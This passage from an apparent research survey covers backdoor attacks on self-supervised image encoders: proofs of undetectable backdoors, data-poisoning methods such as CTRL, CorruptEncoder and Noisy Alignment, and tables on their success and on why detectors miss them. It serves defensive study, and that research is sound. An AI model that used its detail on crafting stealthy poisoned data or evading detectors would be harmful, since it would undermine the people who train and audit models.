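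The white-box results cover two much simpler kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, detecting the tampering is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it is as hard as finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. A user who demanded proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data could still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

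An undetectable backdoor may still be weak. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier better than the attacker's inputs do.

### From these classifiers to real encoders

Bogdanov and colleagues also have the result closest to self-supervised encoders, since it concerns embeddings rather than class labels. An attacker with their key can alter any input while barely changing its embedding. This hidden collision could help someone get an altered image past a filter that relies on the embedding. The sticker on the stop sign does the opposite, since it is a small alteration that moves the embedding a long way.

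The guarantee is stronger than that of Goldwasser and colleagues in one respect, because it also holds against testers with unlimited computing power. The honest and backdoored encoders, weights included, come from nearly the same probability distribution. If the first layer turns *n* input values into *m* numbers, no tester can tell the encoders apart with an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, and accuracy can't fall by more than that either. The proof needs hardness assumptions only to show that nobody without the key can find comparable collisions.

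The proof requires a first layer that is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The other layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Most image encoders train their first layer, so the proof does not apply to them.

To show that an encoder can meet these conditions and still be useful, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. A linear classifier on its embeddings classified about 89% of images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Depending on the settings, the images in a planted collision could be orders of magnitude closer together than other pairs from the same class. However, the guarantee may be weak for an encoder this small. The first layer turns 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57. With an advantage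 of 0.57, a tester could guess right 79% of the time. The paper leaves the exact figure for such an encoder to future work.

Other recent work studies networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend a white-box guarantee of undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. However, their backdoor is in the layers after the encoder, and their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model made by adding random noise to the original's weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such a noisy model doesn't occur naturally, but they only conjecture that their own attack is undetectable.

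None of these theorems covers researchers' actual attacks on self-supervised encoders. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their standard, because existing methods can find the statistical traces it leaves in a network's internal representations. BadEncoder probably fails too, since a tester who knew how clean encoders of that kind usually score on house numbers could spot the rise in accuracy. The theorems prove that some backdoors escape every such test, which is much weaker than proving that a particular backdoored encoder does.

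### Spare capacity

A backdoor can escape clean tests without any cryptography. Manoj and Blum made their idea of spare capacity precise by defining memorization capacity for a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and the correct classifier for some task. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the family can assign any labels while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability one.

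In their setting, the attacker adds mislabelled, triggered examples to the training data. The attack can succeed if the memorization capacity, counted over the inputs that the available triggers can produce, is at least one, and it can't if the capacity is zero. A capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once. The backdoored classifier agrees with the correct one on ordinary data with probability one, so *q* is zero. Then 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is also zero for every *n*, which means that no random sample of clean data would include the trigger.

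For linear classifiers on inputs with *d* values, where real data vary in only *s* directions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If images of 1,000 pixels varied in only 100 directions, there would be room for at least 900 backdoors. The capacity drops to zero for linear classifiers whose data fill a convex region, so some learning problems are immune. More flexible classifiers can have positive capacity even when the data cover the whole input space. In Manoj and Blum's example, the data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, but the classifier can change its answer at isolated points that a random sample has no chance of hitting.

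These results assume two classes, labelled data and a family of classifiers that includes a perfect one. A modern encoder is so flexible that zero capacity seems very unlikely, but nobody can calculate its capacity with a formula like *d* − *s*.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

When the trigger is an everyday object, the test set does contain it, and the difficulty is recognising it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat".

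A large test set of everyday photographs includes plenty of hats, and some of them would cause mistakes. Those mistakes would look like those of a classifier that had learned a misleading association, which happens without any attacker. An adversary can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label a picture "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to it, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR10 images produced the label "deer". They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

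They argue this from examples rather than proving it. The argument is also about where an association came from, which may not matter to the user. If stickers make the classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, the company has a problem whether or not somebody planted the association. A varied test can find such problems, natural or planted, if someone thinks to include the right object. That makes the test worth running, but it offers little protection against an artificial pattern that only the attacker knows.

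Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They showed that no detector can work against every attack without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

So a detector has to rely on an assumption about the attack's structure. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representations, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, where a feature is strong if adding one more example of it changes the model's output a lot. An attacker has less reason to violate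 this assumption, because weakening the trigger would make the backdoor less effective.

They tested the idea on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR10, training 100,000 models for each to estimate how much every image influenced the results. Before the defence, clean accuracy was between 86.2% and 87.1% in all eight cases, while accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. After they removed the most suspicious training images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83.1% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one case the assumption failed at first because there were so many poisoned images that a few more made no difference to the model. The method worked there only after they estimated influence from smaller subsets of the data, which a defender who didn't know about the attack might not have thought to do.

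Manoj and Blum likewise show that a trainer who knows the set of possible triggers can either learn a classifier that resists them or recognise that the training set is corrupt. Both methods need the labelled training data, which the traffic-sign company doesn't have for its encoder.

### Defence without finding the backdoor first

A defender could instead leave the model alone and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses this as a game in which the attacker must be able to plant the backdoor at a randomly chosen input. With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends essentially on the VC dimension of the model's family of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The paper also uses a cryptographic method of scrambling programs to show that no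 efficient defence works for the family of all polynomial-size circuits. That family is extremely broad, and narrower ones can be easier to defend. Small decision trees, for instance, are easier to defend than to learn.

Another option is to neutralise any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues considered averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. This works if the noise is larger than the trigger's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

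Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method grew out of an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, choose a random number *u* and use the program three times, as follows:

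$$(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y$$

The program computes each bracket and then their sum. Each of the three questions is random, so a fault at the particular pair (*x*, *y*) has no special influence on the result. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly correct.

The 2024 paper extends this to cases where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. In the linear case, the defender queries the suspect model at random points on lines through the input of interest and extrapolates. This takes no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, *d*. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so to guarantee an error of at most δ on every input, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most δ/(20*d*) on most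 inputs. With 1,000 input values, that limit is 20,000 times smaller than δ.

Clean accuracy is useful here because the method only requires the model to do well on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. The security assumption is about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control.

Nobody knows a suitable structure for photographs. Whether a picture shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels. It may be close to a linear function of a good encoder's embedding, which is why linear probes work, but that doesn't help the company, because the backdoor acts between the pixels and the embedding. The company would be relying on structure that the suspect encoder supplies.

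## Why are backdoors harder to spot in self-supervised than in supervised learning?

Researchers designed most backdoor detectors for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Such a model has a list of classes that a tester can check one by one, and the poisoned images in its training data often stand out from the clean ones. A self-supervised encoder has no such list, and if it learned by matching views of the same image, its poisoned training images may not stand out much either.

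### The tester does not know the task

A supervised backdoor targets one of the classifier's own classes. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images from all the other classes to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, Neural Cleanse flags it as the likely target.

This search, a form of trigger inversion, produces an anomaly index that grows as the smallest pattern gets further from the typical one. An index above 2 counts as an alarm.

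To use Neural Cleanse on an encoder, a tester first has to build a classifier on top of it. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* before presenting their own detector, DECREE. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR10, with a backdoor that made the embeddings of triggered images resemble that of a digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They built three classifiers on this encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another detector for classifiers. ABS scores a classifier by the success rate of the best trigger it can reconstruct.

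| Classifier's task | Clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (the attacked task) | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Objects and animals (STL10) | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German traffic signs | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

All three classifiers use the same backdoored encoder, but both detectors raised an alarm only for house numbers. The test covered only one encoder, and 2.18 is barely above the threshold. Still, the difficulty is general, because one encoder can be used for many tasks, and the tester has to guess which one the attacker had in mind and find labelled images for it.

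A classifier can also be unsafe even when a scan finds no backdoor. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on poisoned CIFAR100 images and built classifiers for CIFAR10, which has different classes. With SimCLR, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. The classifier assigned most of the triggered images to a single wrong class, which Li and colleagues suspect was the class closest to the original target in embedding space.

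Neural Cleanse scans a classifier's classes, but a zero-shot model such as CLIP has no fixed classes until a user writes a sentence for each one. A tester could write some sentences and scan the resulting classifier, but would again have to guess the attacker's target.

Another type of detector does not rely on classes. It trains a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones. MNTD, one such detector, needs 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored models as training examples. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours as the time it takes to make one backdoored encoder with contrastive learning. At that rate, making 2,048 of them one after another would take more than eleven years.

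### How a trigger becomes part of a class without labels

In supervised learning, the label connects the trigger to the target class. If every image with a certain patch has the label "Rottweiler", the model can learn to classify those images correctly from the patch alone. Self-supervised learning has no labels, so the connection has to come from the images.

Suppose the attacker adds the patch to photographs of Rottweilers. Often both views of a photograph contain the patch and part of the dog, and the encoder can match the views using either one. The patch is easier to match, but the dog also helps, so the embedding represents both. The dog's features place the poisoned photographs near clean photographs of Rottweilers, and the patch places them near one another. If someone later puts the patch on a photograph of a boat, the encoder produces features it learned together with those of Rottweilers.

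Dai and colleagues give a simplified formula for this, which describes the CTRL attack. Suppose that the embedding of an image *x* with trigger *r* is a mixture, (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*), where α is the trigger's share. If *x*⁺ and *r*⁺ are the image and trigger as they appear in the second view, the similarity between the two views is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

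The first term compares the image with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the image with the trigger. Training raises the total similarity, which it can do by making the trigger's embedding more like that of the target class. Real encoders don't combine features this neatly, so the formula is only an illustration. It suggests that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak, because α(1 − α) is largest when α is one half and falls to zero when α is 0 or 1.

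Saha and colleagues also considered whether the encoder might learn the connection by matching a view with the patch to a view without it, since random cropping sometimes leaves the patch in only one of the two views. The one-view test described earlier, in which false positives fell from 461 to 52, counts against this. In a further test, they also added images from random classes with the patch in both views, to make sure that the encoder learned what the patch looked like. False positives stayed low, at 47. The attack evidently needs the patch to appear in both views and mainly with the target class.

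A later attack seems to contradict this. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) aims to put the trigger in one view and the target class in the other. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, it reports an attack success rate of 84.8%, compared with 50.9% for its own run of Saha and colleagues' attack.

The two results are probably compatible. In Saha and colleagues' test, both views came from the same photograph, so the encoder could match them by the dog without using the patch. In the later attack, the views have little in common, so the encoder can match them only by giving the trigger and the target class similar embeddings. The attack depends on random cropping to produce such views. When Chen and colleagues trained without cropping, attack success fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 66.1% to 36.1%, so removing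 it is not a practical defense.

Saha and colleagues also compared six training methods, three of which match views. The table shows the number of false positives on triggered images, averaged over ten target classes.

| Training method | What the network learns to do | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match views | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Match views | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match views, and images similar to them | 13 | 830 |
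| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces of an image in order | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | Tell how far an image has been rotated | 49 | 63 |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 13 | 82 |

This fits the idea that matching views ties the trigger to the class, but Jigsaw and RotNet also produce much worse encoders. Their clean accuracy was about 20%, and an attack can't do well if the classifier hardly recognises the target class. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifiers on ten times as many labelled images, clean accuracy rose to 36% for Jigsaw and 40% for RotNet. The backdoored encoders still produced no more false positives than the clean ones, so low accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.

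The result for masked autoencoders is harder to interpret. A linear probe did poorly on them, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead. Either the training task or the fine-tuning could have weakened the backdoor.

Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder connects the trigger to broad features of the target class. They trained an encoder on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet with Rottweiler as the target. The five most common wrong labels for images with the patch were all dog breeds, including Rottweilers, Dobermans and schipperkes.

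### The same poison with and without labels

Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive backdoors. They poisoned 1% of the images in CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100, then trained networks of the same design either with labels or with one of three contrastive methods (SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo). In most experiments, they added a trigger to images of the target class and left the labels correct. They mainly used the trigger from CTRL, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but also tried small patches. They chose the length of training so that the supervised and contrastive models had similar clean accuracy.

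In experiments with supervised training, the loss on poisoned images dropped much faster than the loss on clean images, in some cases almost to zero within the first few passes through the data, because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class. With contrastive training, the loss on poisoned images fell at about the same rate as on clean ones, and was only slightly lower on CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100.

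The fast drop came back when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored SimCLR encoder on a small labelled dataset with some poisoned images. They attribute this to the labels. But the encoder had already learned to associate the trigger with the target class, which would also make the poisoned images easy to classify.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence for supervised models, isolates the training images whose loss falls fastest, because these are likely to be poisoned, and then makes the model unlearn them. When it isolated 1% of CIFAR10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised learning but 2.4% in contrastive learning. Picking images at random would have caught 1%.

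The contrastive loss still carries some information about the poison. When the filter isolated 5% of the images, it caught 39.6% of the poisoned ones, about eight times as many as random selection would. At 20%, it caught only 63.6%. A trainer who discarded that 20% from CIFAR10's 50,000 training images would lose about 10,000 images and still leave about 180 of the 500 poisoned ones. The remaining dataset would be nearly 0.5% poison, the rate at which Saha and colleagues' attack worked on ImageNet-100.

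### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues then plotted the models' image embeddings in two dimensions. In the plots for the supervised model, poisoned images and clean images of the target class formed separate groups, even though they had the same label. In the plots for the contrastive encoders, the groups overlapped heavily.

To measure this overlap, or entanglement, they used an entanglement ratio. Take *m* clean images of the target class. For each one, find the *k* images with the closest embeddings in a comparison set, which contains equal numbers of images from every class and an equal number of poisoned images. The poisoned images count as a class of their own. If *n<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the number of neighbours of image *x* that belong to class *c*, then

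$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_c(x_i)$$

For example, if each image has 100 neighbours and on average 31 of them are poisoned, the ratio for the poison is 31%.

The poison's ratio was about the same as that of an unrelated class in the supervised models, but much higher in the contrastive encoders. With MoCo on CIFAR100, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the target class's ratio. If the 100 classes and the poison were mixed at random, each would have a ratio of about 1%.

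We should expect some overlap, since the poisoned images are pictures of the target class. The supervised result may be the surprising one, because the network separates two groups of images that show the same kind of thing and have the same label. Li and colleagues point out that the supervised loss only requires the right label for each image. It doesn't require images with the same label to have similar embeddings, so the network can recognise poisoned images by the trigger and clean ones by their content.

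The backdoor also developed alongside ordinary features inside the encoder. When Li and colleagues built classifiers on different layers of a SimCLR encoder, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% at the earliest layer they tested to 83.1% at the last, while attack success rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The two did not develop at quite the same pace, since the earliest layer already supported a fairly good classifier on which the attack barely worked. Using only that layer would remove most of the backdoor but lower clean accuracy by almost 19 points.

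### A trigger can be too strong

A stronger trigger should make a backdoor more reliable, and in supervised learning it does. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the trigger, attack success quickly reached about 100% and stayed there. With contrastive training, it rose and then collapsed. These are the attack success rates for square patches on CIFAR10, whose images are 32 pixels wide:

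| Width of patch | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The smallest patch had no visible effect, since chance alone gives about 10%. The rates for the largest patches were far below chance, which suggests that the trigger still had a strong effect but sent images to another class.

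Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the encoder learns from a poisoned image. If the trigger is too weak, the encoder matches the image's views by their ordinary content, and nothing connects the poisoned images to one another. If the trigger is too strong, the encoder matches the views by the trigger alone, and nothing connects the poisoned images to the target class. The factor α(1 − α) in the formula for CTRL is likewise small at both extremes, when α is near 0 or 1.

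Two further measurements support this explanation. The entanglement ratio rose and fell with trigger strength much as attack success did. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of images with and without the trigger, which indicates how much of an image's ordinary content survives when the trigger is present. In the supervised case, mutual information dropped quickly to its minimum while the attack kept working. In the contrastive case, it declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the content remained.

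An attacker who poisons labelled data can use a trigger that overwhelms everything else in the image. In these contrastive attacks, the poison works only if the encoder still treats the poisoned images partly as ordinary members of the target class. This requirement constrains the attacker, but it also makes the backdoor harder to detect.

### How supervised defences perform

Li and colleagues ran several defences designed for supervised models on both supervised and self-supervised ones. SCAn checks whether the embeddings within a class look like a mixture of two groups. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a strong trigger should still determine the prediction after the overlay. The contrastive results below are for SimCLR on CIFAR10.

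| Defence and measure | Trigger | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: poison caught when isolating 1% of images | CTRL | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| | Patch | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| SCAn: poison caught at 1% false alarms | CTRL | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| | Patch | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| STRIP: poison caught at 1% false alarms | Patch | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index (alarm above 2) | CTRL | 1.47 | 0.72 |
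| | Patch | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Two other defences failed on the contrastive encoders. One, activation clustering, splits each class into two clusters and flags the class that splits most cleanly. Li and colleagues supplied the labels it needs, which a self-supervised trainer would not have, but the target class still split less cleanly than some clean classes.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In the supervised model, removing about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, clean accuracy and attack success fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost all the neurons in the pruned layer were gone.

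### Where the contrast is weaker

The table also shows that some of these failures have little to do with self-supervised learning. SCAn detected nearly as much of the patch poison in the contrastive case as in the supervised one. Neural Cleanse missed the CTRL trigger on average even in supervised models. STRIP detected almost nothing in either case when the poisoned images had correct labels, but it detected 30.6% of the supervised poison when the attacker also mislabelled the images. An attacker can't mislabel images that have no labels, so part of the apparent advantage of self-supervised backdoors comes from comparing them with a cruder supervised attack.

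Entangled images can also stand out by forming an unusually tight cluster among the clean images of the target class. Li and colleagues found that triggered images lay much closer to one another than the clean images of any class did.

Dai and colleagues found the same bunching in 2026. Adding the trigger to test images from different classes raised their average cosine similarity by 0.31 for a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 with the CTRL poison, and by at most about 0.01 for encoders trained on unpoisoned data. This supports the idea that the trigger connects the images that contain it, but it doesn't measure how far those images mix with the target class.

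CTRL, the main attack in Li and colleagues' study, has been difficult to reproduce. On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues reported success rates between 42% and 48%, but Chen and colleagues got at most 4.7% with four contrastive methods, and Dai and colleagues found rates near chance. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues reported 89.1% with MoCo, while the two later papers found about 10% with MoCo v2, an updated version. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to blurring, a common augmentation that can damage the faint trigger.

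These failures limit how widely the entanglement finding applies, but they don't refute it, since a trigger that the encoder never learned can't become entangled with anything. The patch results support the finding, because Li and colleagues saw higher entanglement in the contrastive encoders with that trigger too.

More recent papers tend to cite the finding as established. In the *DEFUSE* paper, Chen and colleagues refer to it when they write that most existing detectors are ineffective in self-supervised settings. But the Noisy Alignment paper, which has the same first author, includes results showing that a supervised detector can work on a contrastive encoder, at least on small images. Beatrix, a detector designed for supervised models, did well on CIFAR10 when it had a small set of clean images. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than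 a random clean one, was 0.91 for Saha and colleagues' attack and 0.99 for Noisy Alignment.

Larger images seem to be a separate difficulty. On ImageNet-100, DECREE and DeDe, two detectors built for encoders, both had an AUC of 0.52 against Saha and colleagues' attack, where 0.5 is chance. In the *DEFUSE* experiments, both detectors were also close to chance on that attack. So the difficulty can't come only from using tools made for supervised learning.

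In encoder tampering, the attacker decides what the changed weights should do, so the backdoor doesn't have to become entangled with ordinary features during training. *DSBA* plots BadEncoder's embeddings and shows the poisoned and clean images in two distinct clusters, which a clustering method could easily separate. In Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR10, DECREE also detected BadEncoder much better than Saha and colleagues' data poisoning, with AUCs of 1.0 and 0.47 respectively. But an attacker who controls the weights can add an objective that hides the separation. In the corresponding plot for the *DSBA* attack, the poisoned and clean images form a single cluster.

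## What must poisoned pretraining data look like to go unnoticed?

In data poisoning, everything the backdoor needs has to be in the images, and the images have to reach the training set. Researchers who design such attacks therefore place requirements on the poisoned data:

- The poisoned images make up a small share of the dataset, usually 1% or less, because an outsider can influence only so many images.
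- They look ordinary, in case a person or a filter examines them.
- They work without labels, because the trainer uses none.
- The trigger survives any filtering of the dataset, and then the random crops, colour changes and blurring of training.
- The attack works without control of training, because the attacker doesn't know which method or network the trainer will choose, or how long the training will run.

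No attack so far meets all five requirements equally well. Triggers that are hard to see tend to be easily destroyed, and the most reliable attacks use rather odd-looking images.

### Images that look ordinary

Saha and colleagues used small coloured patches that anyone who opened the image would see. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, introduced CTRL, whose faint pattern is meant to make poisoned images indistinguishable from clean ones. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) lists later work on triggers that differ from image to image and on imperceptible triggers designed to withstand augmentation.

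Poisoned data has to look normal only if someone checks it. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated datasets don't have to fool human annotators, since there are none. In a dataset of a billion images, a visible patch may be as likely to go unnoticed as an invisible one unless the trainer searches for it automatically.

CTRL's pattern has to be faint only in the training images, so the attacker can use a stronger version to trigger the backdoor later. In the original CTRL paper, Li and colleagues kept the poisoned CIFAR10 images the same and strengthened the pattern on the test images, which raised attack success from 36% to 99%. Clean accuracy couldn't change, because the encoder was the same.

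Ordinary processing can erase a faint pattern. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images, weak noise made little difference, but stronger noise cut attack success to 16% while lowering clean accuracy by only 2.1 points. Blurring also weakens the attack. In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues ran CTRL on CIFAR10 with SimCLR and measured 81.1% success without blurring and 22.0% with it. Li and colleagues don't list blurring among the augmentations in their experiments, which may explain part of the gap between their results and later ones.

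The CorruptEncoder attack, from *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), puts an object of the target class and the trigger into the same unrelated background picture. Like Noisy Alignment, which also uses composite pictures, it relies on random cropping to show the trigger in one view and the target class in the other. Chen and colleagues found that Noisy Alignment also worked with a less visible trigger (88.2% success, against 82.3% with the patch), but its pictures are still collages, and a person who opened one would probably find it strange.

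Because composite attacks depend on cropping, a trainer can weaken them by cropping differently. Zhang and colleagues took the two crops from nearby parts of the image, so that both tend to contain the object or both tend to contain the trigger. Attack success fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. Giving up random cropping left clean accuracy much lower, at 31.1%. Nearby crops may work less well against Saha and colleagues' patch attack, which seems to need the patch and the animal in the same view.

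### Poisoning rates and results

The table compares results from the original papers with later reruns. The rows from 2021 and 2022 show what the first attacks achieved, often with encoders that were less accurate than later ones. Clean accuracy refers to the backdoored encoder. For Saha and colleagues, attack success is the number of false positives divided by the number of test images from other classes.

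| Year | Attack | Tested by | Dataset and training method | Poisoned share (images) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (history) | Patch | Saha and colleagues | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| 2021 (history) | Patch | Saha and colleagues | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes, MoCo v2 | 0.1% (1,300) | 29.7% | 2.0% |
| 2022 (history) | CTRL | Li and colleagues | CIFAR10, SimCLR | 1% (500) | 80.5% | 85.3% |
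| 2022 (history) | CTRL | Li and colleagues | ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 1% (1,300) | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| 2022 (history) | CorruptEncoder | Zhang and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 69.6% | 96.2% |
| 2025 | Patch | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 67.9% | 50.9% |
| 2025 | CTRL | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 67.6% | 1.1% |
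| 2025 | CorruptEncoder, improved version | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 68.0% | 55.1% |
| 2025 | Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% (650) | 68.3% | 84.8% |
| 2026 | Patch | Dai and colleagues | CIFAR10, MoCo v2 | 1% (500) | 75–85% | about 13% |
| 2026 | CTRL | Dai and colleagues | CIFAR10, SimCLR | 1% (500) | 75–85% | 97.9% |
| 2026 | CorruptEncoder | Dai and colleagues | CIFAR10, four methods | 1% (500) | 75–85% | about 10% (chance) |
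| 2026 | Noisy Alignment | Dai and colleagues | CIFAR10, four methods | 1% (500) | 75–85% | above 88% |

Clean accuracy varies a lot between papers because they differ in image size, length of training and the number of labelled images for the classifier, not because of the poison. In papers that also report a clean encoder's accuracy, the poisoned encoder's is close to it. Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder on four downstream tasks, and clean accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.1 points.

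Attack success is much less stable. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 and 650 poisoned images, the patch attack succeeded 9.3% of the time in 2021 and 50.9% in 2025. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5% in a similar experiment. The choice of target class and trigger could explain some of this variation. Across the ten combinations Saha and colleagues tried, false positives ranged from 96 for pickup trucks to 1,480 for tabby cats, or from 2% to 30% of the images that could be false positives. Results from a single combination are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works in general.

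The attack's success also depends on the trainer's choices. With CTRL on CIFAR10, Li and colleagues measured 85.3% success with one network design and 38.3% with another. Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate often reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then declined as training continued. An attacker who doesn't control the training can't stop it when the success rate peaks. Chen and colleagues report success at the end of training, so their figures are closer to what such an attacker could expect.

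BLTO, another attack in the recent comparisons, shows why these figures need a baseline. It uses a trained network to generate its triggers. According to Chen and colleagues, these triggers make images look so much like the target class to an encoder that the attack succeeds 80% to 90% of the time even without poisoning. Dai and colleagues measured success above 90% with all four training methods on CIFAR10, which would make BLTO one of the two best attacks, but Chen and colleagues put its success on CIFAR10 at 9% to 18% after correcting for the baseline. Most of BLTO's uncorrected success there seems to come from triggers that also fool clean encoders.

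### What a low rate costs the attacker

Saha and colleagues measured an average of 1,683 false positives when they poisoned 1% of ImageNet-100, about 1,300 images, and 461 when they poisoned 0.5%, about 650 images. When they poisoned only 0.05%, about 65 images, the average was close to the clean encoder's 23.

Halving the poison cut the extra false positives (those above the clean encoder's 23) from 1,660 to 438, almost a factor of four. A filter that removes half of the poisoned images could therefore remove much more than half of the attack's effect.

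CTRL also weakens at low poisoning rates. On CIFAR10 with SimCLR, Li and colleagues found that raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% increased attack success by 61.2 percentage points, which implies about 24% success at 0.1%. On CIFAR100, success at 0.1% was 12%. Clean accuracy hardly changed between these rates. Noisy Alignment seems to need less poison, since Chen and colleagues report more than 50% success on ImageNet-100 with 0.2% of the images poisoned, or about 260 images.

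Clean accuracy is normal even when 1% of the pretraining images are poisoned. An attacker would still keep the rate low because more images take more work to place and are more likely to be found.

### Does the rate matter, or the number of images?

Papers usually give the poisoning rate, which is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues describe 100 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images as 0.5%, but 100 images are 0.2%. Chen and colleagues describe about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR10 images as 0.5%, but that many images are about 5%. If their count is right, their CIFAR10 experiments used ten times the rate they state. (Their 650 images for ImageNet-100 do match 0.5%.)

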